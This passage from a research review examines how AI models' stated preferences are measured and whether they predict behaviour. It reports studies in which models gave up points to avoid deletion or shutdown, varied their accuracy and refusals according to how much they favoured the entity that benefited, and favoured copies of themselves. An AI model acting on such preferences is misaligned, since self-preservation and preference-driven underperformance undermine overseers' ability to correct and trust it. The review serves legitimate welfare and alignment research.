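Preferences can also change between model versions. In the September card, Anthropic compared several versions on a new set of trades between helpfulness and changes to the model's circumstances. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 ranked the possible changes almost identically (agreement of 0.92), but Mythos 5.1 chose them over helpfulness in 25% of trades and Opus 5 in 41%. As with deployment contexts, the ranking was more stable than the rate at which the models traded helpfulness for the changes.

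Comparing results across cards is riskier. Mythos Preview's 83% in April covers only minor acts of helpfulness, while Mythos 5.1's 25% in September averages over all levels, so the large drop may not reflect a change in preferences. To measure drift between versions, a researcher has to run the same test on both.

Anthropic also interviewed Mythos 5.1 at intervals during post-training. Its views settled early and none changed direction afterwards, whereas a few of Opus 5's had, including its view of Anthropic's right to create it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next release's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the welfare assessment "contained few surprises", though this is a reader's impression of continuity rather than a measurement.

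### Unstable or conditional

If a ranking changes with the task, the model may never have had a stable preference. Or it may have a stable conditional preference, such as favouring the Global South when it writes a vlog script, and the researcher has left out the condition. Trhlik and colleagues take a view close to the second when they describe preferences as a family of stances indexed by context.

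The conditional interpretation is empty if researchers can add conditions after seeing the answers, because some list of conditions will fit any data. To make it testable, split the utility of outcome x, in context c and with wording w, into three parts:

u(x, c, w) = μ(x) + δ(x, c) + ε(x, c, w)

Here μ is the part of the preference that stays the same across contexts, δ is the shift due to the context, and ε is the further shift due to the wording within that context. If ε is large, the preference is unstable. If δ is large and ε is small, it is conditional. If both are small, the preference holds across the contexts tested. The paraphrase results for Llama 70B suggest that its preferences are conditional, at least for countries, since rewording within a context shifted far fewer comparisons than changing the context did. All five models also moved in the same direction in the vlog script,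 which suggests something more systematic than noise.

A stronger test would predict the answers in a new context. A vlog script differs from a news article in several ways, including its informal style and its use of the first person. Researchers could vary these separately and record in advance which one they expect to matter. If the first person causes the shift, a formal first-person newspaper column should produce the same shift, and an informal article that avoids the first person should not.

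Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. To separate them, researchers could ask for three answers in each context: the choice that goes into the piece, the choice the model thinks the user would expect, and, once the piece is finished, the outcome the model itself prefers. If the first answer changes with the second while the third stays the same, the model has one preference and adapts its writing to the user. If the third also changes, the model's own preference depends on the context.

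Even a conditional preference that passed all these tests could be a bad one. A travel vlogger and a news editor have good reasons to lead with different countries. It is much harder to justify treating a death as less important than AI self-modification in a school essay but not in a news article.

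## Do different ways of measuring give the same answer?

Trhlik and colleagues moved a question from a news article to a vlog script, but they still asked for a choice between A and B. Forced choice is only one way to measure preferences, and a ranking that appears only in forced choices may result as much from the method as from the model.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a model minds being shut down. Apart from a forced choice, the main options are:

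- An intensity ramp. The model plays a game in which the option worth the most points also brings a risk of shutdown. The researcher raises the risk step by step and records where the model gives up the points.
- A directly asked exchange rate. The researcher asks, for example, how many hours of repetitive work the model would accept to avoid one shutdown.
- Self-prediction. The model predicts which option it would pick if it had to choose.
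- A questionnaire. The model rates statements or outcomes one at a time, with nothing to compare them to.
- Free writing. The model answers an open question, and a person or another model works out which values the text expresses.

If the model has a stable preference about shutdown, these methods should broadly agree. Economists who survey people about goods with no market price call such agreement convergent validity. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applied these economists' checks to six models, which advised an imaginary household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers at a given annual tax. For a household earning $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended "yes" in all 600 votes of the first round, even at $3,000 a year. When asked instead for the highest tax worth paying, the model gave median answers ranging from $575 to $1,650, even though this household earned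 $100,000.

Together, the two results suggest that Haiku's votes reflect something other than how much it thinks clean water is worth, perhaps a habit of saying "yes" or of choosing the last option, since the prompt always listed "no" first. Either result alone could have been mistaken for a measure of that worth. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, voted "no" more often as the tax rose. But the researchers asked only the four older models the open question, so the newest models' votes can't be compared with open answers.

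### Points against pain

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) introduced the intensity ramp for language models in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*. They told nine models to maximise their points by picking 1, 2 or 3, with each option worth that many points. Picking 3 also brought "a momentary feeling of pain", whose intensity was given as a number from 1 to 10 in one version and as one of eight phrases from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" in another. A second game attached pleasure to option 2. They ran each prompt 50 times. When no option carried pain or pleasure, all nine models picked 3 every time.

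To find where a model gives up the points, the researchers fitted a curve to its choices:

P(picks 3) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁x)))

Here x is the intensity of the pain. At the switch point, x = −β₀/β₁, the model is equally likely to take the points or give them up. If β₀ is 8 and β₁ is −1.6, the switch point is 5, and the model takes the points 83% of the time at intensity 4 and 17% at intensity 6.

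Some models gave different answers on the numerical and verbal scales. GPT-4o switched from taking the points to avoiding pain when the scale used numbers, but made no clear switch when the scale used words. Llama 3.1 405B responded to pain on the numerical scale but took the points however the pain was described in words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched on both pain scales but on neither pleasure scale.

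Some of the inconsistency came from the words used to describe the pain. Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but took them again when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play in more than three-quarters of trials at "extremely intense" and in less than a tenth at "excruciating". Keeling and colleagues suspect that the models did not rank the words as intended. They also argue that a model may have several "pockets of representation" that different prompts reach, so an inconsistent trade-off doesn't prove that it lacks a detailed representation of pain. That argument is reasonable, but a trade-off that changes with the prompt is still not a stable preference.

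### Shutdown, deletion and free time

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) replaced pain with six categories of consequence that might matter to an AI system. Five were unwelcome (less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown and deletion), and one, free time, was a reward. Testing eight models on these six categories gave 48 combinations, and the models played the game 50 times at each intensity from 0 to 10.

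The researchers counted a combination as coherent if the model's choices changed substantially and in one direction as the intensity rose, either gradually or in a sudden switch. Five combinations (10.4%) qualified, 17 showed a weak trade-off, and 26 (54.2%) showed no detectable trade-off.

Those figures don't necessarily contradict Mazeika and colleagues, who found coherent preferences in large models. The prompt told the models to maximise points, and a model that does so at every intensity is consistent, even if it shows no detectable trade-off. Its flat line shows only that nothing on offer outweighed the instruction.

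The "weak" category also includes some very large responses. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 90 percentage points across the levels of capability restriction, but the combination counted as weak because the change was irregular, and a single dip is enough for a change to count as irregular. Of the 48 combinations, 23 showed a statistically significant response to intensity. The 10.4% therefore includes only the combinations whose response curves passed a strict test of shape, and many of the others also responded to intensity.

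The models responded most clearly to the threat of deletion. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the points whenever there was any chance of deletion, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so once the chance reached 50%. A model might avoid deletion just so it can keep scoring in later rounds, so Mikaelson and colleagues repeated the game with a note that this was the final round. The results did not fit that simple strategy.

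Mazeika and colleagues used different models, outcomes and prompts, so we can't tell from the two studies whether the instrument caused the disagreement. Finding out would require an experiment that changes only the instrument.

### Five instruments, the same outcomes

Hung ran such an experiment in August 2026. Eight models gave their preferences about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, deletion of their weights, human oversight, criticism, repetitive work and memory across conversations. Hung tested each model on each outcome with five instruments: a forced choice, a ramp with numbers, a ramp with words, a direct question asking for an exchange rate, and self-prediction. Hung repeated everything five times and collected 11,400 answers.

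The instruments produce scores in different units, such as utilities and switch points, so Hung rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to have the same average and spread. This removes any overall difference between models or instruments and leaves only the profile, meaning which outcomes score higher than others and by how much.

The analysis uses generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that this method estimates how well a score would generalise to other conditions the researcher considers equally acceptable. It does this by dividing the variation in the scores among its possible sources, and the amount attributed to each source is called a variance component.

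| Source of variation | What it means here | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Some outcomes score higher for all models on all instruments | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Instrument × outcome | Some outcomes score higher on one instrument, whichever model answers | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model × outcome | A model has its own profile, and it is the same on every instrument | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Model × instrument × outcome | A model has its own profile, but it differs between instruments | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
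| Repeats | Scores change when the researcher only asks again | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

Two of these components describe what is distinctive about a model: the part that stays the same across instruments (0.0279) and the part that changes with them (0.1963). The dependence ratio is the share that changes:

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876

So about 88% of what distinguishes one model's profile from another's depends on the instrument.

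The generalisability coefficient is the share of variation in a measured profile that would reappear with a fresh sample of instruments and repeats. Averaging over five instruments divides the instrument-dependent part by 5. Averaging over 25 answers, five from each instrument, divides the noise by 25:

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

With only one instrument and one repeat, there are no other measurements to average with, and the coefficient falls to 0.051. Only about 5% of the variation in such a profile would reappear if it were measured again.

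Asking the same question more often barely improves reliability. Even with unlimited repeats, a single instrument's reliability can't exceed 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963), or 0.124. Adding instruments helps more. With five repeats each, ten instruments would give a reliability of 0.516, and about 38 would reach 0.80, a common pass mark. Hung counts only four families of instrument in the published studies.

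### What the 88% leaves out

The dependence ratio covers only differences between models. If every model disliked repetitive work equally on every instrument, that preference would be stable but would add nothing to the model × outcome component.

The same table also shows how far a single model's ranking of the outcomes depends on the instrument, which is closer to what most readers want to know. The stable part now includes what all models share, so it is 0.1883 + 0.0279 = 0.2162. The part that depends on the instrument is 0.3124 + 0.1963 = 0.5087. The instrument therefore accounts for 0.5087 / (0.5087 + 0.2162), or 70%. On this basis the generalisability coefficient is 0.65 with five instruments and five repeats, and 0.21 with one of each. These figures are better than the published ones, but reliability is still poor with a single instrument.

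### Could chance produce the same figure?

Small samples would make instruments disagree a little even if they all measured the same thing. To find out how much, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which all five instruments measured the same true profile for each model. The dependence ratio averaged 0.278. It stayed below 0.365 in 95% of the simulations and never exceeded 0.442, so chance is a poor explanation for the observed ratio of 0.876. The observed ratio stayed between 0.777 and 0.934 when Hung left out one instrument at a time, one model at a time, or the four outcomes that the ramp's intensity words did not suit.

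The simulated range depends on how much the simulated models differ from each other. If they differ a lot, the stable component is large and the ratio is low. The five real models in the main analysis had fairly similar profiles, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95, so simulating models that are equally similar would make the comparison stricter.

### Families of instruments

Hung also averaged the profiles over all eight models and compared the instruments in pairs. Forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and the two ramps at 0.86. The first pair showed no sign of agreement with the second. Forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the ramp that used numbers and at −0.29 with the ramp that used words.

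With only 15 outcomes, those last two correlations are imprecise. The 95% interval around 0.01 runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate correlation is still possible. The negative figure may also be a mistake. Hung had predicted that all the correlations would be positive, and both of the negative ones involve the ramp with words. That ramp needed new wording for pleasant outcomes because the original covered only unpleasant ones. If the new wording reversed the scale, it would make exactly these two correlations negative. Hung checked the direction of every score before the run but can't rule out a reversal.

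A ramp and a forced choice can disagree even when neither contains a mistake. The ramp's prompt tells the model to maximise points, and the forced choice has no such instruction, so a switch point partly measures how readily the model departs from an instruction. The levels of a ramp also aren't equivalent across outcomes. Seven out of ten for criticism can't be equated with seven out of ten for deletion, so a ranking by switch point depends on what the researcher puts at the top of each scale.

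If the instruments measure different quantities, averaging 38 of them would give a very reliable score that is hard to interpret. Working out why two families disagree would make more sense. For example, a researcher could rerun the ramp without the instruction to maximise points and see whether its ranking moves towards the forced-choice ranking.

### Why human oversight passed

Hung then analysed each outcome separately, to see whether the instruments agreed on which models were more willing to accept it. Only human oversight passed 0.80:

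0.154 / (0.154 + 0.047/5 + 0.223/25) = 0.894

Here 0.154 is the variation between models shared by all instruments, 0.047 is the variation that depends on the instrument, and 0.223 is the noise. The models clearly differed in their attitude to oversight, and these differences were largely the same across instruments. For the properties of a successor model, the models differed about as much (0.155), but the instrument-dependent variation was about four times as large (0.195), and the coefficient fell to 0.746. The coefficient for acceptance of criticism was 0.769.

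At the other end, four outcomes scored zero: deletion of the weights, less computing power, leaving a distressing conversation and memory across conversations. Anthropic has already acted on two of these, weight deletion and distressing conversations. The models may still care about outcomes that scored zero, since they may all have the same preference or the instruments may be too crude to separate them. The 0.894 for oversight likewise doesn't show whether the models want more of it or less. It is also the highest of 15 results, each based on only five models, so repeating the study would probably give a lower figure.

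### The missing models

The analysis needs a score in every cell of the design, but three of the eight models, Hermes 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 3.1 70B, had too many missing scores. Hermes 3 hit the length limit on about a third of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18% of the questions, and its exchange-rate scores were all zero, which left no profile to analyse. The main results therefore cover only the other five models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

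Gemini stayed in the analysis, although 96% of its exchange rates were also zero. Rescaling makes the few nonzero rates vary as much as a full profile, so Gemini's profile on that instrument may be mostly noise. This probably inflates the instrument's influence a little, but it can't explain the main result, because the dependence ratio stayed above 0.8 whichever instrument Hung left out.

Asking for the exchange rate directly also produced fewer usable answers than the ramp with words (72% compared with 92%), so a model's refusal rate on one instrument is a poor predictor of its refusal rate on another.

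Two of the missing models, Hermes 3 and Llama 3.1 70B, had been included for a separate comparison. They started from the same pretrained network and differ only in their post-training. Their profiles correlated at just 0.05, whereas Llama's correlated at 0.60 with that of DeepSeek, which comes from a different pretrained network. One would expect this if preferences come mainly from post-training. But only 37% of Hermes's answers were usable, and its profile correlated weakly with every other model's, so noise may be the whole explanation.

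Hung ran the study alone during a research sprint and collected all the answers in under two hours. The study kept the wording and the deployment context fixed and included no task in which a model had to act on its preferences. It is the most direct evidence so far on how much the measuring method affects the answer, but the exact figure of 88% needs to be confirmed in a larger replication.

### Ratings, choices and free answers

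A much larger study, *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), found more agreement. It presented 5,144 situations, from everyday dilemmas to conflicts over AI policy, to 35 model configurations, 15 of them without post-training for dialogue. Each situation came with two or five possible responses. Each model rated every response alone, chose between pairs in both orders, and gave a free answer without seeing the responses. It also filled in a standard 40-item questionnaire about values.

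Of the 35 configurations, 17 gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices. All 17 tended to choose the response they had rated higher. The typical configuration did so about 73% of the time, with tied ratings counted as half. Ten passed every check the researchers had set for reporting an effect.

The researchers then used software to score every response for ten values, such as security, benevolence and power, and compared the resulting profiles. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. It was 0.04 between the questionnaire and free answers.

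In one case, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response that offered support and financial advice, but in head-to-head choices, a different response won all eight of its comparisons. When GLM-4.7 wrote its own answer, it focused on safety and legal options.

The 0.73 correlation in *STONIC* is weak evidence against Hung's near-zero correlations. The ratings and choices in *STONIC* concern the same written responses in the same situations, so they resemble each other more than a ramp resembles a forced choice. Models may also share much of the ranking. For instance, power came last in both choices and free answers. Comparing one model's ratings with a different model's choices would test this. If that correlation is also about 0.7, the 0.73 is little evidence about any particular model.

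The figures for free answers are less certain because they depend on the scoring software. The main scorer found no values in almost half of the free answers, while another found several in nearly every one. No configuration met Chetvergov and colleagues' own standard for coverage, so they don't claim either that ratings and free answers express the same values or that they express different ones.

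They also tested free writing without a scorer by asking models to choose between their own earlier answer and the prepared responses. All 17 configurations with enough data preferred their own. The typical configuration chose its own answer, whichever was shown first, in a share of comparisons 79 percentage points higher than the share in which it consistently chose the prepared response. This could mean that models write what they prefer, but a general preference for model-written text would give the same result. Adding answers from other models would distinguish these explanations.

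*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that ratings and choices agree. Models rated their motivation for single tasks, and in separate sessions chose one of two tasks and carried it out. The larger the gap between two ratings, the more likely a model was to choose the higher-rated task. When a model made the same choice twice, the chosen task had been rated 12 points higher than the other on average.

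### Short answers, long answers and hidden probabilities

Agreement is weaker when the length of the answer changes. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2026) asked models from five small families to resolve 1,360 everyday dilemmas in a short answer, and inferred the importance of 301 values from these decisions. They then asked for 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, with the most important values first, and used the order to infer each value's importance again. With ten arguments, the correlations between the two sets of importance estimates were all below about 0.25.

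Some of that disagreement is noise. When Nair and Wang sampled the long answers again from the same prompt, the average correlation between samples was below 0.5. A measure with such inconsistent results can't correlate closely with any other, so a comparison between instruments needs a retest baseline for each. Noise alone probably doesn't explain the low correlations between short and long answers, though, unless the short answers were also very unreliable. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, but limited tests on versions with about 70 billion gave even lower correlations.

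The way a researcher reads the answer matters too. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked models 206 questions from an international survey of values and read the answers from the probability of each option's letter, the probability of the whole written answer, and the text the model produced. Changing the prompt's style or the options shifted the results of all three methods. The probability of the whole answer gave the steadiest results, and larger models were steadier than smaller ones.

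Steady answers can still be uninformative, so the researchers added a positive control. They asked the models to answer as someone from a particular country, which should move the answers towards those of people who live there. The letter probabilities usually moved the most, while the written text moved much less in several models, including Llama 3.1 70B.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the values predict how a model rates specific actions. If a model's answers rate family as very important, for example, it should favour taking in a couple's elderly parents over finding them a care home. The correlations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, however the researchers read the answers. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the scenarios, and some may not test the value they were meant to. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

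Sometimes two instruments disagree because they measure different things. In a small experiment, Llama 3.1 70B rated how it was doing after every turn of a conversation in which a user insulted it. Later it compared whole conversations and chose which had been better to go through. Neither the sum of its ratings nor the final rating reliably predicted its choice. Changing only the last four turns could reverse the choice, and conversations that ended in an apology and praise did best. In a model or a person, a rating of the present moment need not match a judgement of the whole, so a researcher who wants to spare a model bad experiences would have to decide which to act on.

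## Do measured preferences predict what a model does?

Most of the instruments compared so far record what a model says it would choose or how it rates something. Even if their results all matched, this could come from a habit of talking in a certain way. Predicting behaviour is a stricter test because the preference has to affect a task in which nobody asks about it.

To run this test, researchers first measure a model's preferences. Then, in new conversations, they give it a different task whose result could depend on those preferences. The conversations have to be separate because a model with its earlier answers in context often adjusts its later ones to be consistent with them, as *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) warns.

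### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested five leading models on 72 entities of a single type. They don't name the models or the type. They ranked the entities from each model's pairwise choices and also asked each model to rank 36 of them directly. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. As a control, they also had the models sort the entities alphabetically, and that order had almost nothing in common with the models' preferences.

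The researchers then compared the preferences with several kinds of behaviour. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the behaviour follows the preference ranking exactly.

| Behaviour | Link with the preference ranking |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities should get $1,000 | 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing a user's $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 in all five models |
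| Refusing to give donation advice | 0.57 to 0.83 in all five models, with more refusals for low-ranked entities |
| Answering questions about a passage, so that the user can donate a prize to an entity | 0.64 and 0.55 in two models, −0.24 in one, no significant link in two |
| Research tasks and hacking challenges that earn an entity a donation | No significant difference in any model |

The strong match between the models' measured preferences and their donation advice is closer to agreement between two wordings of a question than to a prediction of behaviour. The researchers measured preferences by asking which entity "has the most positive impact on the world", and a user who wants to know where to donate is asking almost the same thing. The models' advice matched their pairwise choices slightly better than their direct rankings did. The question is also about impact, which isn't quite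 the same as preference. Someone can believe that malaria nets do more good than a local theatre and still prefer to give to the theatre.

The refusals are better evidence, because nobody asked the models to show their preferences by refusing. Slama and colleagues counted the attempts needed to get a usable answer, up to 100. But controversy could explain part of the link between low preference and refusal, since models may both rank controversial entities low and be cautious about them. The models' reasons for refusing fit this explanation. In three of the five models, the need to stay neutral accounted for 27% to 30% of refusals about the least preferred quarter of entities, but 1% to 2% for the most preferred quarter.

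Preference had a tiny effect on accuracy. The model with the strongest link between the two answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 answers out of 9,427. Its correlation was still 0.64, because a correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, not by how much. With thousands of questions per entity, even a very small difference can appear consistently.

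One model showed the opposite pattern. Its correlation of −0.24 missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance, but its correlation on a second set of questions, −0.29, passed. This model also refused more often when a correct answer would benefit an entity it ranked highly. Slama and colleagues had decided beforehand that an effect in two models would count as weak evidence of a general pattern, and they found an effect in two.

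The agentic tasks, in which models used tools over many steps, could have revealed only a much larger effect. The researchers compared each model's five most preferred entities with its five least preferred, which gave 400 runs per group on the hacking challenges. If the runs are independent and models solve about 80% of the challenges, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of around eight percentage points or more, which is over ten times the gap on the reading questions.

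### From principles to cases

Gu and colleagues asked models 23 general questions, with ten paraphrases of each, and then gave the models concrete scenarios. For each question, they compared how often a model endorsed a principle with how often it chose accordingly. The difference averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 to 1. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, although it made choices in the scenarios.

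Some of this difference is probably noise. The measure ignores the sign of each difference, so random variation pushes the average up. If a model endorsed a principle half the time and also acted on it half the time, the two rates, each measured from ten answers, would still differ by about 0.18 on average.

Also, some of the general questions are not about the model's own preferences. One is whether people value looks over money when they choose a partner. In the matching scenarios, the model plays Peter or Kate and picks between a more attractive partner and a better-paid one. GPT-4.1 answered that people put looks first, then chose looks as Peter and money as Kate. That is good evidence of a gender stereotype, but it doesn't show that the model acted against a preference of its own.

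Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the scenarios were hypothetical and so revealed nothing about real choices. They had 20 models choose a task and then carry it out. In one experiment, the options were a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. The model has to do the task it chooses, but it makes the choice in the first line of its reply, before doing any work. The experiment therefore shows which tasks models pick, but a separate test is needed to find out whether they do the preferred ones better.

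Whether measured preferences predict a model's choices can also depend on whether the model is forced to choose. Mahajan and colleagues ranked each model's values using questions that allowed neutral answers. These rankings predicted the model's choices in dilemmas only when it had to pick a side. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models, because the models rarely picked a side. Putting each model's own ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas did not reliably bring its choices closer to the ranking, and the Claude models' choices moved further from it.

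### Predicting one conversation from others

Researchers can also predict a model's behaviour from its earlier behaviour, without using stated preferences. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (Hua, Engels and colleagues, 2026, Alignment Forum) used replies to almost 44,000 chat questions that each set two values against each other. A grader model had scored how strongly each reply expressed either value. The paper used these scores to estimate the strength of 3,302 values in each model. The difference in strength between two values gives the log-odds that the model will favour one over the other.

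The rankings predicted the winner in held-back questions 62.4% of the time for o4-mini and 88.1% for Grok-4, against 50% by chance. The researchers then had an AI auditor hold longer conversations with four of the more predictable models, covering 20 pairs of values. The higher-ranked value usually came out stronger in these conversations too, though less reliably in GPT-4.1 mini, where the differences in strength were smaller. For example, "dramatic craft" was 1.73 ahead of "narrative restraint" in GPT-4.1 mini, which implies it should win about 85% of the time, and 7.10 ahead in Grok-4, which implies over 99.9%. The researchers picked pairs with large differences, so the test provides little evidence about the many values that rank close together.

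The rankings generally failed to predict refusals. Hua and colleagues rewrote requests that models sometimes refuse to appeal to a value the model ranked highly, but this usually did not make the model more likely to answer. They suggest that training gave models firm refusal rules that override other values. The rewrites may also have been too weak. Grok-4 ranks academic excellence highly, so in one rewrite a user who wants reasons why women are terrible drivers also boasts about a calculus exam. Answering would not advance academic excellence, so even a model that valued it greatly would have no reason to comply.

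### Putting a price on a preference

A preference may predict a model's behaviour when the model gives up nothing by acting on it, but disappear when the model has to make a sacrifice. If researchers increase the sacrifice step by step, as in an intensity ramp, the point at which the model changes its choice measures the strength of the preference relative to what the model has to give up.

Tagliabue and Dung tested this with three Claude models. They asked each model what it would like to talk about and wrote letters on those topics. The model then explored a virtual building with four rooms of 20 letters each, one room for each kind of letter: its favourite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. It toured all four rooms first, so it knew what they contained.

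When the models could move freely, Claude Opus 4 read 42% of its letters in the favourite room and Claude Sonnet 4 read 55%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read 26%, about the share expected from random wandering. Stated interests therefore predicted the behaviour of two of the three models.

In a second condition, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the room of criticism cost 2. Opus 4's share fell to 36% and Sonnet 4's to 28%. In a third condition, the models instead earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for entering the room of criticism. Opus 4's share was 33% and Sonnet 4's was 25%.

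Tagliabue and Dung argue that these shares still indicate a strong preference, because the favourite room was ten times as expensive, or paid a tenth as much. But the coins bought nothing, and the models had no information about their value. One entry fee also let a model read every letter in the room. In the reward condition, a model could collect coins by walking in and out without reading anything, and Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 in ten minutes.

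Another problem with the shares is that they include the first four letters of each session, which the models read before they learned about the coins. In the reward condition, Sonnet 4 started in its favourite room in 80% of sessions and read only about ten letters per session, 2.5 of them in that room. It may have read most of those 2.5 letters before the rewards began. Counting only the later letters, and attaching the coins to letters instead of doors, would give a much clearer measure of preference strength.

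Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) varied a trade-off more directly in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, which studied whether models act with consideration for other models' welfare. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 monitored a conversation in which one AI agent insulted another, and could step in or let the conversation continue. The researchers told Claude how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it intervened.

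| Conversations left unreviewed | 0 or 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions to intervene | 100% | 92% | 68% | 48% | 35% | 28% | 18% |

The switch point is close to 30 conversations. Opus also seems to have taken the price into account. In the batch with prices of 30 and above, the researchers asked it afterwards what constraints it had worked under, and it named the price all 480 times.

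However, the table covers only three of the six conversations that Cassel and colleagues tried. In the other three, Opus intervened 80% to 100% of the time at every price. With those included, its overall rate at the highest price is between 49% and 59%. The switch point also moved between experiments. At a price of 30, Opus intervened 68% of the time in a version that named the insulted model and offered slightly different options. Even identical runs of that version differed by up to 35 percentage points for a given model name.

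It is also unclear what Opus gave up by stepping in. It was told to keep conversations healthy, and the conversations it left unreviewed might have contained other insulted agents. When stepping in meant skipping many reviews, doing it less often may therefore have been the best way to protect agents overall. The falling rate shows that the number of skipped reviews affected Opus's choice, but not how much Opus would give up for another model's welfare.

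In another of their experiments, the sacrifice was easier to interpret. Opus had a budget for six items, and if it gave up one, a second agent with no money could buy all eight of its own items. Opus shared in 55% of sessions when the other agent was labeled "Claude Opus 4.8" and in 21% when it was labeled "GPT-5.5". Which model was actually behind the label made no significant difference.

The label's effect doesn't by itself show that the preference is unstable. In a rerun with summaries of its reasoning, Opus sometimes wrote that a copy of itself was trustworthy or not a real competitor, which would be a reason to treat it differently. But a general concern for other models' welfare would not explain why one name gets so much more help than another. Cassel and colleagues acknowledge having no strong evidence that concern for welfare causes any of this behaviour.

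### Precise scores that move with the prompt

Models' stated answers are sometimes too unstable to be good predictors of what they do. In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave models a 42-item questionnaire that psychologists use to measure people's well-being, on topics such as autonomy and purpose in life. The models answered each item in a separate conversation. The table shows the average total score over 20 rounds, with the standard deviation between rounds in brackets. Totals can range from 42 to 294.

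| Prompt style | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questionnaire | 170.3 (3.9) | 177.7 (4.8) |
| Reply inside a code block | 190.6 (2.9) | 204.0 (4.5) |
| End each sentence with a maths symbol | 172.2 (5.0) | 194.1 (3.8) |
| Add a flower emoji after every word | 175.0 (5.0) | 199.1 (3.5) |
| Rate an unrelated fictional dialogue first | 202.2 (6.9) | 198.7 (4.7) |
| Assume a dislike of cats | 198.0 (6.3) | 195.5 (4.2) |

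Scores vary little within any one style. A researcher who used only the plain questionnaire could report Sonnet 4's well-being as 170, give or take 2 points, while one who put the dialogue before each item would get 202 with nearly the same confidence. The gap is about eight times the standard deviation between rounds of the plain version.

As with paraphrases, repeating one style more times would not resolve the disagreement. Sonnet 4's six averages have a standard deviation of about 14 points, so any score from a single style is uncertain by roughly that much.

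The dialogue may be partly relevant, since its characters admit to self-doubt and feel better for talking about it. But asking for a code block has no emotional content, and it raised Sonnet 4's score by 20 points. Tagliabue and Dung note that small changes to the prompt can produce very different results, and they conclude that the questionnaire does not measure one stable state. Anyone using it to predict behaviour would first have to choose which of the six scores to use.

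### Two readings of a failed prediction

If a model's stated preference is steady but has no visible effect on a task, the model may have no preference beyond a way of answering questions, or it may have one that the instruction to do the task well outweighs. Slama and colleagues consider both explanations. The rankings may reflect associations from the training data that don't guide action, or training models to be helpful may overwhelm their preferences.

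An instruction could mask most of a preference's effect on how often a model does its best. Suppose the instruction adds 4 to the log-odds that the model does its best, and a preference adds 0.2 for a favoured cause and subtracts 0.2 for a disliked one. The model then does its best 98.5% of the time for the favoured cause and 97.8% for the disliked one, a gap of 0.7 percentage points. Without the instruction, the same preference would produce rates of 55% and 45%. We can therefore infer little about the strength of the preference from a gap of less than a percentage point on the reading questions.

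But researchers could use this explanation to excuse any failed prediction unless they say in advance where the preference should show up. If an instruction is outweighing the preference, the effect should grow as the instruction gets weaker, whereas if there is no preference, the effect should stay at zero. Researchers could test this by giving the same models the same causes under a strict instruction, a loose one and none at all. Tagliabue and Dung's free exploration gives some support to the idea that instructions can outweigh preferences. They told the models little more than that they were agents reading letters, and two of the three models followed their stated interests. However, the models and preferences differed from those in the accuracy tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

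There are also more mundane explanations. A model may not believe that the donation is real, or may be unable to answer more accurately than it already does. Slama and colleagues kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, which left little room for extra effort. A useful positive control would be to openly instruct the model to do worse for low-ranked entities. If its accuracy still barely changed, the task would be a poor test of preferences.

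The difference matters for safety because a preference that training only suppresses could still affect behaviour when instructions are ambiguous. A successful prediction would not settle the question either, since a single trained habit could produce both the stated preference and the behaviour.

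## What besides a preference could produce a consistent choice?

A model can choose consistently for reasons other than a preference, such as a trained habit. Researchers can detect some of these, such as always naming the first option, simply by varying the order. The six described below can keep choices consistent even when the wording, format or task changes. Each therefore needs its own test, using a case where it would lead to a different answer than a preference would.

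### Refusals and disclaimers

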